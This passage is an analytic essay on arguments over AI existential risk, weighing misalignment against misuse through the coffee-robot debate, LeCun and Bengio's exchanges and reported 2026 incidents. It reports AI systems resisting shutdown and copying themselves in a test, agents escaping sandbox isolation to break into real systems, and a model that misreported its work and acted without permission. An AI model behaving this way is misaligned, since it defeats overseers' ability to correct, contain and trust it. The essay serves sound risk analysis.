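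The coffee robot shows that a machine can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown without any survival instinct. This one example is enough to refute the suggestion that machines are safe because they did not evolve, but it does not prove that any real system will behave this way. Russell supplied the button and assumed a robot that knows what the button does and finds the best plan. Zador compared pressing it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a correct answer but an unlikely first guess. To forecast how real systems will behave, we would need to know how often preventing a shutdown would help achieve the objectives that developers are likely to choose, and whether training produces systems that act on this. Participants in the 2019 exchange hardly discussed either question.

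Some experiments on real chatbots have a similar limitation. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) examined a test that Geoffrey Hinton had cited when he said of chatbots, "They want to survive like we do." The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email about plans to shut it down because the company had lost interest in that goal. The email also included details of how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. Hinton defended his interpretation with the argument about subgoals, much as Olds had. But the researchers had supplied the goal, the threat and the means of escape, as Russell did for his robot. A chatbot that copies itself under these conditions is evidence that real systems can act on such reasoning, but not that they often would.

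### Four premises

The reply "we simply won't build it that way" is easier to assess as an argument with four premises:

1. Designers choose the system's objective.
2. They can foresee which objectives would be bad.
3. They will add safeguards.
4. The safeguards will work.

If all four are true, no AI system will cause a catastrophe that its designers did not want.

Designers choose how to train a system and how to score its behavior. But training only adjusts the system toward behavior that scores well, and systems with different aims or habits can earn the same score. Russell and LeCun mostly wrote as if engineers put a goal straight into the machine, which isn't how developers make today's chatbots. LeCun came close to saying so in 2019, when he wrote that AI systems optimized an objective during training and afterward carried out their task "with no regards to the objective". He found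 this reassuring because it meant the systems could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. Anyone who uses a chatbot can now give it a goal too, and an instruction to pursue something "at all costs" is the kind of moronic objective that LeCun thought no designer would choose.

LeCun himself gave up the idea that designers can foresee every bad objective, because it contradicts the first item on his list of agreements. In a 2023 conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he said that companies had predicted some side effects of social networks' ranking algorithms and fixed them in advance, but had fixed others only after they occurred. His real argument is therefore that people will correct their mistakes in time.

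That has worked for many technologies, but it requires that people survive the first serious failure and can still change the system afterward. Cars met both conditions, because a crash kills only a few people and a car doesn't resist a recall. In the same conversation, Ng said that even powerful governments cannot shut off a pathogen after its release, but a government can make a company shut down its AI servers. This is a good point about a system that stays on those servers. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, a capable enough system would have a reason to leave them, so Ng's reassurance assumes part of what the two sides disagree about.

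The comparison with brakes was meant to show that designers will add safeguards, but the history of the car is less encouraging than LeCun suggested in 2019. As he told Ng, the first cars "didn't have good brakes" or safety belts, and manufacturers added these gradually. Competition can even lead people to remove a safeguard they already have, as Uber's engineers did when they turned off their self-driving car's emergency brake. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their products safe, so the history doesn't show that they will leave safeguards out. But it does answer the question of why anyone would be so stupid. The people involved were often in a hurry or had not yet learned what could go wrong.

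LeCun also argued in 2023 that people were very unlikely to be smart enough to build superintelligent systems but not smart enough to give them good objectives. The two tasks take different skills, though. Developers can make a system more capable by training it on more data with more computing power, without gaining much understanding of what it has learned to pursue.

The robot's penalty fully prevented the action it covered but did nothing about the door. Whether safeguards are good enough also depends on how often they can be allowed to fail. Bengio's 99.9 percent referred to solving the alignment problem as a whole. If it instead described the safeguards on each powerful system, and failures were independent, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one failure among a thousand such systems. People would accept that risk if a failure meant a bad social media recommendation, but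 not if it could cause extinction.

### From accidents to designs

During the exchange, LeCun compared AI to early jetliners that lost their wings and conceded that there would be mistakes. But he disagreed that there was a high risk of "accidentally building existential threats to humanity", adding: "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such."

Between the two statements, a claim that misalignment is unlikely to be catastrophic has become a claim that only misuse can be. Someone who doubts that the risk of an accident is high can still think an accident possible and worth some effort to prevent. But if existential threats have to be designed, there are no accidents of that kind to prevent, and the only people to worry about are those who would build such a threat on purpose.

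As in the check on equivocation above, it helps to replace the ambiguous term. If "existential threats" means dangers from systems that do what their operators wanted, the sentence is plausible. If it means dangers from systems that do what their operators did not want, the sentence requires people to deliberately design something they did not want. It sounds like common sense only to someone who is already thinking of misuse.

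Russell's counterexample was climate change, which many people consider an existential or nearly existential threat. He wrote that nobody created corporations to endanger humanity, but fossil-fuel companies pursued profit as a fixed objective and, in his view, outwitted everyone else. The example has weaknesses. Many experts doubt that climate change could cause extinction, and by Russell's own account the companies anticipated global warming decades ago, so they foresaw the harm even if they did not seek it. Climate change is also a structural risk that involves no AI system. But LeCun had said that existential threats *have to be* designed, and a single threat that nobody designed would refute this. LeCun himself had already come close to naming one when he called society's occasional failures to control corporations and governments a more immediate existential threat than AI.

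He may have meant only that a machine cannot threaten humanity unless engineers deliberately give it the power to do so. That is a reasonable claim about nuclear weapons, which nobody builds by accident. It is less convincing for general-purpose AI, because developers have ordinary commercial reasons to build systems that can write software, and such a system may also be able to break into computers.

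*Don't Fear the Terminator* ends with the same step. Zador and LeCun imagine that, at worst, armies of superintelligent robots might fight World War III. Even then, they write, the robots would "remain under our command, and we will have only ourselves to blame". They had argued only that a takeover was unlikely, but their worst case leaves it out.

### The dispute in 2026

LeCun and Bengio resumed the argument after the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. By then Bengio was no longer a mediator. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he told a symposium there that advanced systems in controlled experiments had tried to resist shutdown, lied to achieve goals and behaved differently when they knew they were being tested. He thought instructing systems to be helpful and harmless was not enough, and proposed building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict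 the world without goals of its own.

LeCun rejected the premise in a post that *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes. He did not think any system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are "intrinsically unsafe", but gave the opposite reason, that they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. His alternative is an "objective-driven" design in which, "by construction, the system *must* fulfill the goal we give it" and must also respect its guardrails.

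Part of this disagreement may be about the word "objective". Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a podcast and career-advice organization, that his approach only requires a change to the training objective and the way the system learns. So a Scientist AI would have an objective in the sense of a standard that its training rewards, but not in the sense of an outcome it tries to bring about in the world. LeCun's objection works against a system that has neither kind of objective. A definition won't settle whether a system of the kind Bengio wants could be useful enough to compete with agents that do pursue outcomes.

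The post also changes what "we simply won't build it that way" can mean. In 2019 LeCun presented it as a prediction about what sensible engineers would do. By 2026 companies had built their most powerful systems on a technology he considers intrinsically unsafe, so his proposal for a different design is now a recommendation they have not followed. Bengio and Russell also recommend building AI differently. All three could be right that a safe design exists, but that would help little if the leading companies kept using another one. Even in LeCun's design, a guarantee that the system will respect its guardrails covers only the guardrails someone has thought to include, and the coffee robot was respecting its safeguard term when it locked the door.

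In October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted without authorization, LeCun defended his position in an interview with *Fortune*. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain an agent during tests. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

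The coffee robot also does exactly what its designers asked. If nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, the incident counts as misalignment by the intent test, even if the agents were faithfully pursuing their assigned task. LeCun may well be right that better sandboxes would have prevented it, and in that case OpenAI deserves the blame. But he had argued that competent people would not leave out the safeguards, and he was now saying that one of the world's leading AI companies had built bad ones.

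At an event in Seoul on October 12, LeCun responded to worries about losing control of AI. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, quotes him as saying that AI takeover is science fiction and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also argued that progress is gradual, so no AI with superhuman powers will suddenly appear, which supports his view that people will have time to correct mistakes. He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Such fine-tuning mainly protects against misuse and would do little to stop an agent that breaks out of a sandbox while working on a legitimate task.

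Bengio has come to distrust his earlier optimism. In 2019 he thought it reasonable to expect that researchers would be able to handle misaligned values. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he wrote that he used to tell himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find fixes in time. He now attributes this to motivated reasoning. His change of mind is not evidence about AI systems, but he has also pointed to experimental results. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he wrote that researchers observe more deceptive and self-preserving behavior as AI systems get better at reasoning and planning.

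One event from September 2026 offers some support to each side. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and had not done (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). She said it was also more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

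OpenAI had not wanted a model that behaved like this, and the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks on its own. This counts against the idea that developers simply choose what their systems will do. But the company's tests found the problem before the release, and it cancelled a product it had been about to launch, as LeCun's argument about correction would predict. One rare cancellation does not show that every company would do the same, and tests are less reassuring if models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Still, a proponent who cites the model's dishonesty should also mention that OpenAI caught it.

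## The reply "humans are the real danger"

Other critics reply that AI is dangerous because of the people who use it, run it or sell it. Many commentators made some version of this argument in the fall of 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put human extinction in the headlines.

### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Coxon, who was 27, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He announced his resignation on September 8 in seven posts on X. In one, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026). Paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reports that his first post had 169 million views within five days. It also points out that Coxon had spent only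 about four months at Anthropic and had not worked on alignment there.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

Both men made AI the subject of the sentence, so these remarks alone could describe a terrorist attack. The rest of what they wrote makes that reading unlikely. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Such a plan would be little use against a terrorist whose AI system obeys him. Coxon, whose posts the Associated Press covered in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), warned mainly about misalignment, describing superhuman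 systems that would "acquire real power and resources".

Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Hubinger considered current risks low. He was therefore talking about systems that nobody has built yet, while many of the replies were about existing ones.

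### Which humans?

The commentators blamed different people. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, published on the technology site VentureBeat, Franzen (2026) worried most about malicious users who would send AI on "destructive missions" against other people. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, the columnist Michael Hiltzik (2026) blamed the people behind the systems, writing that they had encouraged the systems' behavior and "taken their eyes off the ball".

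Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, blamed AI companies, which sell to governments that want to spy on people, have become enormously rich and talk up an arms race with China. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay in the British magazine Prospect, blamed the way the industry had framed the debate. He described extinction by AI as a story the industry had imposed on everyone else, with help from old tales about intelligent machines and from journalists who defer to technologists.

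Only some of this is misuse under the intent test. A malicious user and a government that orders mass surveillance both intend the harm, but an engineer who leaves an AI agent running unattended does not intend for it to break into another company. Ball's complaint is about who gets to define the problem, and it would apply whichever risk the industry chose to talk about.

Most of these commentators also gave reasons to doubt misalignment itself. Franzen believed that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and so would not exterminate us deliberately. But an AI could know that people want to live without caring whether they do. It could also do enormous damage without aiming to kill anyone, like the system in the vaccine story, whose only goal was for the trial to finish.

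If Franzen were right, his argument would also give us less reason to fear the worst kind of misuse, because a system that valued humanity's existence for its own reasons would presumably refuse to help a terrorist end it. His fear of malicious users makes sense for attacks that fall short of extinction, or for systems less capable than the ones he expects to be kind.

Franzen also argued that people could fight a hostile AI with comparably powerful AIs on their side. LeCun made a similar suggestion in 2019. This defense is reasonable if only an occasional system goes wrong, but much weaker if the defenders were trained with the same methods as the attacker and have the same faults. It also assumes that somebody has aligned at least a few very powerful systems, which is the problem Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan for.

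Gyges's main argument was that people can unplug today's AI, which depends on them for electricity, hardware and constant maintenance. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own power, spare parts and guarded warehouse. This is a useful reminder of how much a rogue system would need, but the threshold may be too high, because a system that copied itself onto other people's computers would use their electricity and repair staff. As far as anyone has reported, the agents in the summer's incidents did not copy themselves, but they did get into computers they had no permission to use.

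Hiltzik relied partly on Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at RAND. Vermeer called forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. In 2025 he and his colleagues had examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They did not rule it out, but found that an actor trying to cause it would have to overcome significant constraints.

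This is probably the best argument against extinction in these pieces, because it is about how hard it would be for anyone, human or AI, to kill everyone. For the same reason, it doesn't support the idea that people are more dangerous than AI, since terrorists would face the same constraints. It also offers little reassurance about a disaster that kills ten million people.

Ball said that the real counterargument was "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". This is a fair objection to anyone who believes in a 10 percent risk only because an Anthropic employee said so. People who build a technology are not automatically experts on how it will affect the world, and Ball was dismayed that so few journalists had asked where the claims came from. But a self-serving industry can still be right, and Ball's own history of the idea also includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the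 physicist Stephen Hawking, who were not selling AI.

### The missing premise

Without these extra arguments, the reply is only that people will use AI for harm, so AI acting on its own is not the danger. That conclusion does not follow, just as the existence of arsonists does not show that a house's wiring is safe.

The inference also assumes that AI systems reliably do what people tell them. If they do, every harmful act by an AI system traces back to somebody who ordered it, and it makes sense to worry about that person. Most commentators left this assumption unsaid, but Gyges wrote that "AI pretty much does what people tell it to do". Gyges added that getting AI to follow instructions was supposed to be a hard problem, but that it either never was one or no longer is, because developers now train models to do it and the training works.

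Much of this is true. Hundreds of millions of people give chatbots instructions every day and mostly get what they asked for. But "does what people tell it to do" can mean either that the system carries out the words of an instruction or that it does what the person intended. The inference depends on the second meaning, because a misaligned system can still carry out the words. Gyges's evidence often supports only the first. For example, Gyges wrote that the systems that broke into real companies had been told to hack into things and "just hacked into the wrong things".

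Hiltzik went further and wrote that the systems were "still under their handlers' control". He pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards before July's attack on Hugging Face to see what its agents would do. But according to Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, the models got around controls that were meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI wanted to see the models hack, but only inside the test, so its staff were not in control of what happened even though they were responsible for it.

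Hiltzik also wrote that "Nothing AI does happens entirely on its own", citing two disputes over whether AI systems had borrowed from human researchers in making scientific discoveries. His statement is true, because people build, train and start every AI system, but their involvement in an event does not show that they chose it. The statement is also true of the vaccine story, in which the drug company gave the order, though it built nothing.

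Anthropic's account of its own incidents is a better test of the premise, because the company changed its mind. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Hall reports that Anthropic first described these as failures of operations more than of alignment, which is close to what Hiltzik and Gyges say. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it emphasized alignment instead. It said the bad test setups had made the break-ins possible, but the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to break in.

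So the premise is false if "reliably" means always. It could still be true most of the time, which is enough for many purposes but not for the systems Hubinger was warning about, where one exception might kill everyone.

Gyges also answered this, arguing that smarter systems get better at working out what people really want. This has probably been true of most everyday requests. It suggests that misunderstandings will become rarer, but a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. The model that OpenAI withdrew in September was better than its predecessors at difficult tasks and also more likely to go ahead without permission. This is only one model, but it shows that a system can get better at difficult tasks without getting better at staying within its permissions.

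*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls a similar reply the Argument from Human Frailty, the view that we can minimize the existential risks from AI by dealing with familiar human limitations. The paper objects that dealing with those limitations might itself require studying extreme scenarios. It adds that advanced AI may differ from other technologies more than the argument assumes. A gun can be misused, but it can't test its restrictions on its own, as an AI system might.

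### Three claims behind one slogan

"Humans are the real danger" can express at least three claims:

- Misalignment is impossible, or at any rate isn't a real phenomenon.
- Misalignment is possible but less likely than misuse.
- Whatever the odds, talk of misalignment takes attention away from harms that AI is doing now.

Someone can accept any of these claims without accepting the others. Hiltzik moves among them in a single column, and a defender of Coxon's warning who refutes the first may wrongly think they have refuted the whole reply.

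Gyges came closest to claiming that misalignment is impossible, under the heading "Rogue AI Aren't Real". But a few paragraphs later Gyges called the recent incidents "a manageable problem" and recommended that companies watch their systems the way regulators watch airlines and banks. There would be nothing to manage if systems always did what their operators intended. Misalignment may never cause anything worse than break-ins and embarrassments, but that is a claim about how bad it can get, and the fact that people are dangerous doesn't support it.

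### Is misuse more likely?

The claim that misuse is more likely is much easier to defend. Misuse requires only a capable system and someone with a motive to cause harm, and people have wanted to hurt each other throughout history. A misalignment catastrophe requires a system that acquires the wrong goals, hides or defends them, and has enough power to do great damage.

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an essay written before the release of GPT-4, adds that progress toward AGI is gradual and that each powerful system reaches the public soon after a research group builds it. OpenAI stopped users of its image generator DALL-E from making pornography and pictures of famous people, but when Stable Diffusion, a similar model without those restrictions, became freely available, people promptly used it to make both. The essay argues that, before AGI, a system that is not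 quite superhuman will be good enough to help with a massacre, and that some people will try to use it for one.

The essay responded to the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had put the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15 percent if someone develops AGI by 2070. It objected that this figure assumes humanity survives the deliberate misuse of earlier systems. If the chance of surviving that misuse is *s*, the risk from misalignment is 0.15 × *s*, or 12 percent if *s* is, for example, 0.8.

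In the comments, the author went further and put the figure "well below 5%". For that to be right, something would have to remove more than two-thirds of the original risk. The author suggested that misuse might destroy us first, that defenses against misuse might also make alignment easier, or that the difficulty of preventing misuse might slow or stop AI research. All of these are possible, but the author gave no numbers for them.

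One reader replied that misuse can spare us from facing misalignment only if the misuse is close to an extinction-level event, and doubted that systems short of superintelligence could cause one. The author answered that somebody could tell every new model to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity, and that this order should succeed at least slightly sooner than an innocent request that goes wrong. The reader thought the time difference would be very small.

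Another reader argued that developers who want a system to refuse harmful requests, even from a cunning adversary, must first be able to determine what the system does at all, which is the problem of misalignment. If that is right, defending against misuse depends on alignment research, so the claim that misuse is more likely gives little reason to neglect that research.

The essay was also only partly right in predicting that deliberate use would cause serious harm well before misalignment did. By the summer of 2026, AI agents far short of superintelligence had broken into real systems against their developers' wishes. Nobody died, and misuse may still have done more damage overall, but misalignment became a problem before people had dealt with misuse.

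LeCun's 2019 remark that badly controlled corporations and governments are the more immediate threat is a comparison of the same kind. It could be true, but it is a strange reason to be relaxed about AI, since corporations and governments are building it. If society cannot always control a company, it has less reason to trust that the company will control its AI systems.

Even if misuse is likelier, it doesn't follow that it deserves more of our attention. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, gives a standard way to break risk down:

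risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of the dangerous event, exposure is the value of what it threatens, and vulnerability is how much of that value would be lost. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills ten million people, and a 0.1 percent chance that a misaligned system kills all eight billion of us. The attack is a hundred times more likely, but the expected number of deaths is one million for the attack and eight million for the misaligned system.

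Benthall would object to this calculation. He complained that nobody had specified the hazard beyond "AI", and he observed that many people consider more mundane losses far more likely. He has a point, because a calculation like this can make almost any danger look urgent if the stakes are large enough and the probability is a guess. If the chance were one in a million, the misaligned system would account for only 8,000 expected deaths. Someone who thinks the probability is that low should say so and explain why, using an argument about AI systems rather than about people.

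There is also a chance that neither risk will come first. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists several ways AI could turn out badly, including catastrophic misuse, and guesses that the most likely is a "hot mess" with many causes and no single event to point to.

### Does the warning crowd out present harms?

The complaint about distraction is different because it could be right even if the warning is true. Hiltzik wrote that such warnings distract from harms the industry is already causing, such as environmental damage from data centers and job losses.

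The case for this view starts from the limited time that legislators, journalists and researchers have. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that such speculation is bad for the regulation of harms that AI is doing now. Critics say the attention should go instead to problems such as the market power of the largest technology companies, society's dependence on their infrastructure, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

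Bareis and his colleagues also show that the idea of extinction has spread into politics. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the 2023 extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. In California, the organization behind that statement helped draft a bill on catastrophic harms, which the governor vetoed. These examples show that extinction has gained attention. Showing that it crowds out other concerns would also require evidence that another concern lost attention as a result, such as a bill on AI in policing that failed because legislators were focused on extinction.

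The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with.

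A poll from the week of Coxon's resignation, cited by Franzen, fits this pattern. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned firm, found that 64 percent of about 2,300 respondents thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually, while 80 percent expected extensive job losses within ten years. Critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI. A single poll also can't show what people would have said without the news, but respondents were clearly still thinking about jobs despite the extinction story.

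*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* concluded that the distraction claim lacked empirical support. There is now evidence against it as a claim about what the public worries about, though a headline in an experiment has less influence than weeks of news coverage. That evidence doesn't cover legislatures or research funders. The claim could still be true of them, because they have to divide a fixed number of hours or a fixed budget.

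### Reckless companies

Coxon himself warned about reckless companies, though some people who say that such companies are the danger think they are contradicting him. In one of the posts that paddo quotes, he wrote that Anthropic understood the stakes but was "locked in a race to get there first", because its people believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He used recklessness to explain how a system that nobody can control might come to exist. A company in a hurry trains a model it does not understand, tests it too little, and gives it access to too much.

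Such a catastrophe would still be misalignment by the intent test, even though the company would be at fault. If a firm skips inspections and its dam bursts, the firm is to blame for the flood, but an engineer still has to find out why the dam gave way. Hiltzik quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed the Hugging Face incident on the people who had failed to design safe tests. She may be right about the blame, but that wouldn't explain why the models behaved as they did once they had the chance.

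Some of the commentary that autumn blamed people without rejecting the warning. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why we give ruthless private companies so much power over the future, whether or not AI brings about our extinction. Cook (2026) blames billionaires in the title of *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us*. Despite that title, he also warns about misalignment, writing that a superintelligence would have goals we cannot begin to fathom and would probably care about us no more than we care about ants.

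People who accepted the warning disagreed about how far to trust the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models and did not think a private company should decide to build superintelligence. Amodei proposed slowing down and letting outside evaluators watch, without halting the training of new models. A critic who says that AI companies are the danger is taking Coxon's side in this disagreement.

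Hiltzik and Gyges disagree with Hubinger about whether care would be enough. Hiltzik thinks people can control AI systems if they make the effort, and Gyges thinks companies have mostly started making that effort since July. Hubinger thought Anthropic was already trying its best and was still not clearly on track to solve the problem. The security researcher Artem Dinaburg, whom Hall interviewed, took a position between them. He regarded the incidents so far as security failures and thought better security practices might be an easier place to start, but he acknowledged that alignment looked much harder than his own work.

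## Answers that switch to the misuse version

Coxon's critics answered a warning about misalignment by talking about dangerous people. Proponents of such warnings sometimes make the same switch. If a critic insists that nobody would build a dangerous system, or asks for a concrete example, a proponent may answer with a power-hungry company or a terrorist, and listeners can easily miss that the subject has changed from misalignment to misuse.

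### "Somebody will build it"

Yoshua Bengio gave a version of this answer in the 2019 Facebook argument over Stuart Russell's coffee robot. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records that he summarized the dispute about misalignment and then raised "another issue". Even if researchers learned to prevent misaligned AI, he asked, how could anyone guarantee "that no single human will act stupidly" and unleash a dangerous system? He thought greed for power was a more likely motive than stupidity, and he worried even about AI well short of superintelligence. He wrote that companies had already lied to sell cigarettes and oil, and that things would get worse if AI gave a single person or organization more power.

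Stupidity and greed can lead to different risks. If a company rushes, skips safeguards and loses control of its system, that is misalignment, because nobody there wanted the result. If a politician uses an obedient system to seize power, that is misuse. Greed can lead to either, since a founder who is greedy for market share may lose control of the product, and one who is greedy for power may use the product to gain it.

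The two scenarios also depend on different assumptions. A reckless builder is a serious danger only if carelessly built systems tend to get out of control, which is what Russell and LeCun were arguing about. The power-hungry politician would be dangerous even if LeCun were right that safe systems are easy to build. Pointing out that the world contains ruthless people therefore gives a good reason to worry about misuse, but it doesn't show that safe systems are hard to build.

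LeCun replied that societies have used education and laws to correct people's objectives for millennia. He expected AI to be much easier to control than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, by modifying its firmware if necessary. That would make misalignment easier to correct, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because the people Bengio had in mind could change the objective too.

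Bengio had also written that the "value alignment problem" applies to powerful people and companies. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark used the word similarly when The Hub (2023) interviewed him before a public debate in Toronto. He imagined a mass shooter giving orders to a superintelligent AI that always obeys its owner, and said that the human was the unaligned one. Using one word for a murderer and for a machine that nobody can control makes it easier to confuse the two.

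LeCun told the same outlet that people will not want dangerous machines, so there is no incentive to build them, "except if you have bad intentions." He pointed out that in the 1950s people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, then dropped the idea because it was too dangerous. His exception makes it easy for a proponent to switch to misuse. But "somebody will build it" is also a fair answer to his main point, because it takes only one builder to ignore the danger. Suppose that each group able to build a dangerous system has a 1 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. With five such groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 5 percent. With 500, it is more than 99 percent.

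The number of groups depends partly on what developers give away. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio warned about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A user can delete the code that contains safety conditions, or retrain the model to undo some of its safety training. Those safeguards exist largely to stop users from doing harm, so removing them mainly increases the risk of misuse.

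Bengio has also made the argument about loss of control. In *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*, he said he feared someone would build machines superior to us that pursue their own goals instead of ours. He thought governments should make this a crime, as they have with human cloning. In this scenario, the machine ends up in charge even if its builder is reckless or malicious.

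Bengio's term "rogue AI" can hide the difference between misuse and misalignment. His essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. The definition does not require the system to disobey anyone, and the fastest route he describes is for someone who wants to destroy humanity to build such a system for that purpose. By the intent test this is misuse, although most people would probably take "rogue" to mean that the system had turned on its makers. The essay discusses genocidal humans and unintended goals under separate headings, but someone who hears only that experts fear rogue AI cannot tell the two apart.

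### Why the example is so often a pathogen

When people who warn about AI risk are asked how AI could kill large numbers of people, they often mention an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack. Bengio's essay suggests they do so because misuse is easier to explain. He called the genocidal human the simplest scenario to understand, and wrote that how a misaligned system becomes harmful is less well known and less clear than how people become bad actors. A pathogen is also a way for software without a body to kill people, and a terrorist already has a motive, so the speaker doesn't have to explain where a machine would get one.

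But a pathogen is a weapon that could appear in a story about either misuse or misalignment. Bengio imagined someone asking an AI to fix climate change. The system designs a virus that decimates the population, because the instructions don't make clear enough what counts as harm and people are the main obstacle to solving the problem. A terrorist might use the same virus, but in Bengio's example nobody asked for it. Cyberattacks can also result from either, as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed. If a proponent names only the weapon, listeners have to guess who wanted to use it.

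Tegmark's interview with The Hub is an example of this problem. He began by separating rogue AI from malicious use, and added a third danger, that companies, armies and governments would hand over decisions to AI because their competitors had. Later he described someone asking an AI to develop a bioweapon to kill all humans, and concluded that "if we can't control the AI, we can't control any other tech either." But in his example, the person who wants to kill everyone does control the AI. Tegmark may have meant that society can't control who uses it, which is a reasonable worry about misuse. Listeners could also take him to mean that the system would escape, which his example doesn't illustrate.

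If someone uses a terrorist to illustrate a claim about misalignment, a critic can show that the terrorist would probably fail. The audience may then think the critic has answered the original claim.

One trial is particularly easy to use in this way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no experience of such work. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which would normally block dangerous requests, were off.

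The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The study mainly tested whether they could complete three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

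Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

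These results are weaker evidence against a benefit than they may seem. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a huge benefit unlikely for beginners using those models, but a moderate one remains plausible.

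It is reassuring evidence about one kind of misuse. It does not show how much AI would help a trained virologist, who could spot a wrong sequence and ask better questions. Participants also did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials, as a terrorist would. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do, or what it could do with better tools.

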